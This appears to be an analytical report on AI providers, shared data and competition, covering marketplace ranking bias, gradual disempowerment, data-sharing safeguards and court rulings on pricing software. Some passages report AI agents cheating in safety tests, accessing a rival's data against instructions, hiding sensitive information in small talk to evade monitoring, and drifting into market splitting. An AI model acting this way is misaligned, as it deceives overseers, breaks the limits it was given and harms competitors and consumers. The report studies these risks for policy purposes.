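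In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding-tool start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic wanted to keep its scarce computing power for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

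Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself about two months later. It told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and noted that Anthropic still had access to its models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

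These disputes were about access, and neither OpenAI nor Windsurf publicly accused Anthropic of exploiting their confidential data. The OpenAI case suggests that a provider can find out how a competitor uses its product. The Windsurf case should worry ordinary customers more, since by Kaplan's account Windsurf lost access largely because of who might buy it.

An AI provider can gain when its customers compete harder, which gives it a reason to encourage at least some kinds of rivalry. Qian and colleagues modelled one provider that serves two competing companies. Policies that made the companies compete harder on quality raised the provider's profits and lowered the companies' profits, probably because better products need more fine-tuning.

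### Shopping assistants that a marketplace can steer

AI providers also act as intermediaries between shops and their customers when an AI agent does the buying. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) examines the risk that a marketplace and its sellers will both learn to exploit the agent's biases in ways that harm the shopper.

Language models often favour whatever comes first. In one test that Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose products from the top half of the listings 77 percent of the time. A marketplace can profit from this bias by selling its top positions, and a seller can profit if its descriptions contain phrases the model favours. Both can find out what increases their profits by trial and error, without knowing that the model is biased.

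Affonso simulated a marketplace with six sellers and one assistant for 20,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. The products differed in quality and had fixed prices. The marketplace decided how much its ranking depended on quality and how much on sellers' bids. It could also award badges and display decoys, which are products meant to make another look better. The sellers decided how much to bid and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. All of them learned through Q-learning, the method used in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

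The assistant was a fixed formula, not a real language model. It scored each product as

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

and was more likely to choose products with higher scores. The bias term included 1.30 for first place and 1.20 for a badge.

| Who was learning | Shopper's gain (quality minus price) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with honest descriptions and ranking by quality | 0.303 | |
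| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the separate effects had added up, shoppers would have lost 17.4 percent, less than half of the actual loss. Manipulation by sellers helped shoppers when the marketplace ranked by quality, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could afford more manipulation. When Affonso fixed the ranking rule in advance, manipulation hurt shoppers only if the ranking ignored quality completely. Shoppers still gained when bids had a weight of two thirds in the ranking.

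The size of the loss is less convincing. With these numbers, the best product scores only about 0.05 more than the worst before the bias is added, so an unbiased assistant using the same formula would choose almost at random. Shoppers would then gain about 0.14, less than they got when both sides exploited the bias. Shoppers did well in the fair market because the marketplace put the best product first with a badge, and the biased assistant chose it.

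The marketplace-only result is also puzzling because, as the paper describes it, the marketplace had nothing to gain from changing its ranking. The marketplace earns money only from winning bids, and sellers never bid in this test. The simulation does show that shoppers with a biased assistant depend heavily on whoever sets the ranking. Amazon controls both its marketplace's ranking and an assistant, Rufus, which it says 250 million customers have used.

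Vertical tacit collusion differs from tacit collusion between rivals. The simulated sellers didn't keep prices high for fear of retaliation, and the marketplace had no agreement with them. Affonso argues that competition authorities that look for coordination would therefore miss the harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all these cases, people at some company still decide what the AI is for. But companies might hand over so many decisions that people eventually lose control of the economy, even if no AI ever plots against its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

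1. Large systems such as the economy and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and because the systems need human work. Pay for labour has been about 60 percent of US output for over a century.
3. If AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence. They have less money to spend, strikes lose their force, and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens.
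4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could permanently lose the power to direct resources, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

Competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase or investment will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. The same pressure could push rivals to delegate to the same few providers, though Kulveit and colleagues don't specifically discuss AI systems that can see into many competing companies.

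The third step is the easiest to dispute, because earlier machines also replaced a great deal of work, yet labour kept its share of output. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines did narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking, whereas AI could do nearly all cognitive work. Anthropic's usage data partly support both sides. People exchanged about 1.5 times as many messages with Claude on tasks typical of well-paid jobs as on tasks typical of low-paid ones, so they were still closely involved. But a typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in Claude's chat products and only one human prompt in Claude Code.

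People could also live on income from shares or state payments instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but say that people might then be rich and still have little say over what the economy produces. Losing that influence would matter, but it would be much less serious than the last step, and people would still have money and votes to resist further decline.

Governments could also intervene. The Agri Stats and RealPage settlements show that courts can restrict profitable uses of data, but both came years after the alleged conduct began. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but a permanent loss is much less certain because it would require every major government to fail to respond while it still can.

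### The capital singularity

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) raise a similar concern, based on the economics of information, in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Its producers can earn a return only if something stops others from using it freely, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting useful insights.

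AI removes much of that difficulty. Once everyone can analyse the same public information, the advantage goes to whoever has the most money to act on it. Investors and companies then have a reason to merge, because each combination is worth more than its parts. They also have a reason to let a few people or AI systems direct the combined funds. At the extreme, financial, informational and market power end up with a few actors or even one, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity". They expect the winner to be unsafe, because more cautious competitors would have fallen behind.

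The argument requires large investors to earn a higher *rate* of return than small ones. Suppose one investor has $90 billion and another has $10 billion. If both earn 10 percent a year, the larger investor keeps 90 percent of the total indefinitely. If the larger earns 12 percent and the smaller 8 percent, the larger investor's share reaches about 95 percent after 20 years.

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the historical evidence does not settle whether size improves returns. They predict that AI will settle the question in favour of size, but they do not model or measure how large the advantage would be. Size also has disadvantages, since a very large fund moves prices against itself when it trades, and merger law can block combinations of companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model gives some independent support for centralisation, but only where the gains from coordination are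 large enough.

Vincent and colleagues argue that freely available AI models may not spread the benefits more widely, because the best models may stay private and people would still need capital to profit from open ones. They also doubt that regulation would be enough, given the political influence of AI companies. They propose that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies.

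### An AI with aims of its own

Neither of these arguments requires an AI to pursue an aim that its owner did not set. To use its access to competing companies for such an aim, an AI would need data from several of them, a way to act on it, and an aim that lasted long enough to matter, and it would have to escape notice. Separate copies that each serve one customer lack the data, unless they find a way to communicate. An AI agent that books freight for ten competing shippers might already have both the data and the means to act.

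There appears to be no publicly known case of an AI system using competing companies' data to pursue an aim of its own. There is good evidence of a more ordinary problem, agents breaking rules to complete their tasks. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

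Cheating on a task doesn't show that an agent has a lasting aim, and agents may cheat more or less often in everyday work than in safety tests. But an agent under pressure to cut one shipper's costs might look at a rival's bookings even if its instructions forbade it. Access controls that the agent cannot change would protect the rival's data better than an instruction.

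## Oversight options compared

Governments can limit what someone with a view into many competing companies sees, what they do with the data, or who may have that view at all. Each limit works against some harms but not others. For example, a firewall could stop Amazon from copying a merchant's lamp, but it would not stop meat processors from raising their prices after they all read the same report.

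### Older and coarser data

Rivals find it harder to watch one another when shared data is aggregated and old. The Agri Stats settlement requires both, and RealPage may train its models on landlords' nonpublic data only if the data is at least a year old.

Ageing the data makes a cartel more fragile but can't rule one out. It lengthens k, the number of periods before rivals notice a price cut. In the earlier example, collusion holds if d^k is at least 0.60. If year-old data is the only way to catch a cheat, k is 12 months and each company needs a monthly discount factor of at least about 0.96. A company that discounts the future at 5 percent a year has a factor of about 0.996, so it still wouldn't cheat, though a manager who expects to change jobs within the year might.

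A plant manager can learn from old data that other plants use less feed, but old data is nearly useless for spotting a stolen card or finding a port with spare room. Setting the same minimum age for data in every industry would therefore destroy some valuable services. Allowing only totals and averages keeps more of the data's value, but a reader can sometimes work out one company's figures from them. Companies can also get around both limits by asking one another directly.

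The best evidence concerns reports that stopped altogether. The government's economist in the Agri Stats case estimated that pork and turkey prices fell when processors stopped participating, but this is one side's estimate. There seems to be no study of what happens when reports with coarser, older data replace detailed ones. Agri Stats could provide a test if it restarts its pork and turkey reports under the settlement's limits. If prices then rose faster than costs and demand could explain, the limits would look too weak.

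### Training a model together without pooling records

Companies can train a joint model while each keeps its own records, a method called federated learning:

1. A coordinator sends every company a copy of the same model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own records, which stay on its own computers.
3. Each company sends back only the changes in the model's weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out again.

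Banks could use this method to learn what card testing looks like without sharing their customers' payment records. It protects the records from a coordinator that wants to read them and from criminals who break into the coordinator's computers.

Some information still leaks because each company's changes to the model depend on its records. Researchers have reconstructed training images and sentences from such changes. Encryption can hide each company's changes so that the coordinator sees only the total, but a total reveals a lot when few companies take part. Suppose two equally large companies train a model that consists of one number, the average discount for large customers. If the result is 7 percent, the company that gave 4 percent knows that its rival gave 10. Adding random noise would make the rival's discount harder to work out, but it would also make the model less accurate.

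A model trained through federated learning can also weaken competition, even if no record leaks. If landlords jointly trained a rent-setting model, it could learn how few tenants leave when every building raises its rent, and each landlord could then use that information to set rents. Federated learning is therefore a poor safeguard for pricing, although it is a reasonable one for fraud detection.

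*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a simpler alternative to federated learning, which it says often needs sophisticated infrastructure to work between competitors. Companies send raw records to a trusted central body, which passes some of them on. The company with the most data receives everyone's records, and the others receive just enough to keep relative market shares unchanged.

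Suppose a company with N records closes a sale with probability N/(N + 100), and customers choose between companies in proportion to those probabilities. One company has 300 records and a 75 percent success rate, and the other has 100 records and a 50 percent success rate. The larger company receives all 100 of its rival's records and reaches 80 percent, while the smaller receives only about 14 records and reaches 53 percent. Both make about 7 percent more sales, and customers still split 60 to 40.

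In this model, companies compete on the quality of their predictions rather than on price, so customers gain too. A competition authority might be more concerned about the scheme in a market where prices can move, because it would try to keep market shares fixed, as many cartels do. The central body would also be able to see into the competing companies itself.

### Firewalls and monitors

Some holders need the data to do their job, so the rules have to govern what they do with it. Amazon has to know what is in its warehouses, and Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act forbids it only from using merchants' data to compete with them. Such a rule can also block useful work, like a warning from BlackRock that too many Aladdin clients own the same bonds. People can evade a firewall by passing on a conclusion instead of a file.

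In 2017, the FTC reviewed its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and judged that all the orders for mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain had succeeded. Those orders relied mainly on rules of conduct. But there were only a handful of them, and the agency was evaluating its own work. By comparison, when merging companies had to sell selected assets, competition recovered in about 70 percent of cases.

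Live Nation's record is worse. When the concert promoter merged with Ticketmaster in 2010, a consent decree restricted how it could use ticketing clients' data and banned it from punishing venues that chose another ticket seller. In 2019 the Justice Department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken the ban on punishing venues. A court extended the decree by five and a half years and added an independent monitor.

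A venue knows when someone has threatened it and can complain, but a company may never find out that its data has leaked to a rival. A clean record like Optum's is therefore weaker evidence that no data has leaked than it may seem.

A monitor helps mainly by making misuse more likely to be discovered. In the earlier UnitedHealth example, a monitor who raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 30 percent would raise the expected cost of misuse from $110 million to $660 million a year. Monitors can read access logs and interview staff. They could also plant records of a fictitious product and see whether the retail side reacts, which would test for leaked conclusions as well as leaked files.

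The temptation to misuse companies' information remains after monitors leave. Rules can also cover the wrong problem. Vanguard's commitments in the coal case hardly restrict what it may learn from companies, and the EU's DORA rules mainly concern whether a supplier's systems keep working.

### Separating the holder from its rivals

Structural separation goes further and forbids the data holder from competing with the companies it observes. Amazon could run a marketplace or its own shop, but not both. Nobody would then have to prove what a retail manager knew, because the company running the marketplace would have no retail managers.

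Separation would not have helped in several of the best-documented cases. Agri Stats did not produce chicken itself, and App Annie's alleged misconduct was selling information to traders. Separation also gives up benefits, such as the cheaper shipping that Zhu and Liu found when Amazon began selling merchants' products itself.

India tried a partial separation in 2019, when it barred foreign-owned marketplaces from hosting sellers in which they held a stake. Amazon cut its stake in the parent company of Cloudtail, a big seller on its site, from 49 to 24 percent, and Cloudtail soon resumed selling there. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on how much shared ownership the law allows before it treats two companies as linked. We can't infer from this case how a complete separation would affect prices or new products.

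### Capping investors' stakes in rivals

In 2017 Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a limit on common ownership. An investor could own no more than 1 percent of a concentrated industry unless it held shares in only one company in that industry. Index funds could also exceed the limit if they were free-standing, voted their shares in proportion to other shareholders' votes and stopped talking to the companies' managers.

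The cap's effect depends on how investors respond. Suppose one fund owns 10 percent of each of two equal rivals, and all other shareholders are tiny. Each company's profit weight on the other is then 1. If the fund moves all its money into the first company and another fund buys into the second, both weights fall to 0. But if ten funds with 1 percent of each company replace the original fund, the formula still gives a weight of 1, because no investor has a large stake in only one company. The cap would then work only if ten small funds influence managers less than one large fund does, which is plausible but excluded by the standard formula's assumptions.

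Lambert and Sykuta make the main argument against the cap in *The Case for Doing Nothing About Institutional Investors' Common Ownership*. They say that the theory ignores investors' holdings in other industries and makes unrealistic assumptions about managers, and that the studies behind it can't show cause and effect. Even if common ownership weakens competition somewhat, they expect a cap to do more harm than good by burdening businesses and courts with difficult decisions, depriving savers of useful investments and possibly leaving managers with less supervision.

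Later work supports their point about other industries, since Azar and Vives associated common ownership across industries with lower air fares. The objection about cause and effect applies less to newer work that doesn't rely on the concentration index, such as the study of generic drugs. Still, no country appears to have tried such a cap, and the evidence is too divided to justify reorganising how millions of people save. A ban on specific conduct, such as pressing rivals to cut output, does much less harm if the theory turns out to be wrong.

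### The law on shared pricing software

Some cases are easy because the companies explicitly agreed to collude. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do it. Most users of the same software have made no such agreement, or none that anyone can find.

US appeals courts have considered one vendor's hotel software twice. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's program to price rooms. The hotels adopted it separately, starting with Caesars in 2004 and ending around 2014. They gave it nonpublic data, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data in another's recommendations. The guests also abandoned their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. Their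 remaining argument was that the many separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

The court upheld the dismissal of the case. It said that plaintiffs must show a causal link between an agreement and a restraint on competition, and that nothing in the licences stopped a hotel from setting its own prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal (Perlman, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*, 2026).

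The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* warned that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. Calder-Wang and Kim provide some support for this concern. They found signs of coordination among users of LRO, a program that by most accounts did not pool nonpublic data.

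In July 2026 the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, about Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same software. It was the first appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests who sued in this case did allege an agreement among the hotels, and said the software processed each hotel's nonpublic data together with its competitors'.

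The court needed more than similar behavior by the hotels to suspect an agreement. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) lists the reasons it accepted. Room rates had risen by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. That is odd because casinos earn money from guests who gamble, so at least one hotel should have cut its rates to fill its rooms. The hotels also knew that their competitors used Cendyn, had chances to talk at industry events, and had suddenly changed a long-standing way of doing business.

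The court did not treat the hotels' ability to reject recommendations as decisive, because they allegedly accepted 90 percent of them. It also said that guests did not have to explain how secret software worked before they had any right to inspect it. This matters in practice because the vendor usually holds the evidence of how data moves through a program.

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) say in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the two rulings arguably conflict. But the Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another, so the conflict may be smaller than the outcomes suggest. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that a claim of agreement can go forward if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive nonpublic data through the software, and fails without that allegation.

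California is one of two states that have written their own rules. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies when two or more companies use a method that relies on competitors' data, public or not, to influence prices, output or pay. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and separately bans coercing anyone to adopt a price the method recommends. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether it includes making a recommendation tedious to reject, as RealPage allegedly did.

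Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) points out that the law may not make much new conduct illegal, because a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion. Its larger effect may be on procedure, since a plaintiff now has to make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. More cases will therefore reach the exchange of evidence, including weak ones that are expensive to defend.

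New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covers only housing. Software performs a "coordinating function" under the law if it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. Training an algorithm on the data counts as processing. The law applies to both public and nonpublic data, according to Albertson, Ensign and colleagues in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, so it is stricter than RealPage's federal settlement.

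| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show |
|---|---|
| Federal law, agreement among users | Competitors agreed with one another; circumstances can be enough to suggest it |
| Federal law, separate licences (*Gibson*) | The licences themselves restrained competition in the users' market |
| California, conspiracy | Someone used or distributed a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy |
| California, coercion | Someone who used or distributed the algorithm coerced another company to adopt its price or terms |
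| New York, vendor | The vendor knowingly or recklessly facilitated an agreement not to compete, for example by licensing coordinating software |
| New York, landlord | The landlord knowingly or recklessly set rents or other terms on such software's recommendation |

New York can't currently enforce the last of these rules. RealPage sued, and on September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the landlord provision while the case continues. She held that a recommended rent is commercial speech even if software produces it, and that the provision probably doesn't fit its purpose closely enough to justify restricting that speech. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) notes that she called the decision a "close call" and that the same reasoning could threaten other laws on pricing software. New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request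 (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

### When nobody has agreed to anything

None of the federal or California rules would cover two hotels that buy different pricing programs if each program tracks the other hotel's public rates and learns that price cuts are unprofitable. Guests would pay more, but the hotels would not have made an agreement, pooled data or coerced anyone. Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers behaved in much the same way.

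New York's landlord provision comes closest to filling the gap for rents, since it covers public data and applies even if landlords have had no contact with each other. It might even apply to a program that one landlord runs alone using rivals' listings, though the wording is ambiguous. But it also covers software that helps tenants, as rent-setting programs appear to have done during the financial crisis.

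A general ban on tacit collusion would be hard to obey, because companies have to watch rivals' prices to compete and a judge can't sensibly order a company to ignore them. In Britain, the CMA can investigate a whole market and may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached any understanding. It could, for example, limit how often prices change. But it would have to design a rule for a market it may misunderstand, as Danish regulators misunderstood the concrete market when they published prices there.

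### Testing the algorithms

A company could test its pricing program in a simulated market before using it. The tester would run the program against copies of itself and against different programs, and force a price cut as Calvano and colleagues did. This would show whether the program had learned to punish price cuts, but it would miss prices that stay high without the threat of punishment.

In a small experiment, Jain and Kiran (*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, 2025) had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to produce over ten rounds. The agents split the market perfectly after two rounds when given a prompt about efficiency, each taking over one product, but had only partly specialised after five rounds when the prompt was about beating the competitor. Jain and Kiran propose that companies test several prompts before deployment and disclose the ones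 they use for pricing.

Ten rounds of one simple market can't show that efficiency prompts generally cause collusion. But the result fits Fish and colleagues' finding that innocent-looking changes in wording affect prices, and it is a good reason to test prompts as well as code. The CMA also recommends this, along with explicit instructions not to collude.

Passing a test against simulated rivals would mean little by itself, because the outcome depends on the rival, as Keppo and colleagues found when they paired different types of program. A company could choose rivals that made its program look competitive, or change the prompt after the test. Regulators could reduce these problems by choosing the rivals themselves and requiring a new test whenever the model or prompt changes. The cost would fall hardest on small companies, which might respond by renting a shared program that has already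 passed.

Logs are probably more useful than tests run in advance. If a company records the data, prompt and model version behind each price, an auditor can rerun a decision without a rival's nonpublic figures and see whether the price changes, much as Fish and colleagues did with their agents' notes. This would show whose data affected the price, which customers and rivals can't see from outside.

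An auditor reading a log can still miss sensitive information hidden in what looks like small talk. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents that had been told not to share such information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

Regulators are also building tools to decide what to investigate. The CMA said in a March 2026 post that it was using machine learning and AI agents to screen markets for algorithmic collusion, and AI to look for rigged bids in public procurement. It employs data scientists and engineers who can examine a company's algorithms. In the post, the CMA reported no case of algorithmic collusion found by screening, so it is too early to say how well the screening works.

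False alarms will be a problem even for a good screen. If 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a screen flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the others, it will flag 16 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones. About three out of four alarms will be false. The CMA treats screening as one part of its evidence, not a replacement for legal and economic analysis, which seems right given how many alarms could be false.

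People inside a company may be a better source. The CMA's leniency policy now covers companies that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and the CMA pays informants up to £250,000. Informants can expose a vendor that secretly pools data, but they are less likely to expose a program that learned to keep prices high without anyone noticing.

### Regulators as holders of a vantage point

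An authority that collected every company's prices, costs and logs would see more than Agri Stats or RealPage did. It would also have far more leverage, since an authority such as the CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual turnover. A government could use the same data to favour a national champion or to punish a company that opposed it. American officials had a similar fear about LOGINK. Even an honest authority could lose the data to criminals, as Change Healthcare did, or publish too much of it.

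This is a good reason to limit the authority's access, but not to remove it. Auditors can run their tests on the company's own computers and take away only the results. A court can approve access to named companies for a fixed period, and an outside body can check who at the authority opened which files. These limits slow investigations and hide patterns that appear only when someone compares companies.

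The conflict hardly arises for some work, such as finding rigged bids in public procurement. An authority has to compare rivals' offers to do this, but public buyers already hold those offers. A live feed of every private company's prices and costs would be a much larger step. The CMA can already investigate a particular market, which suggests that an authority can do a good deal without such a feed.
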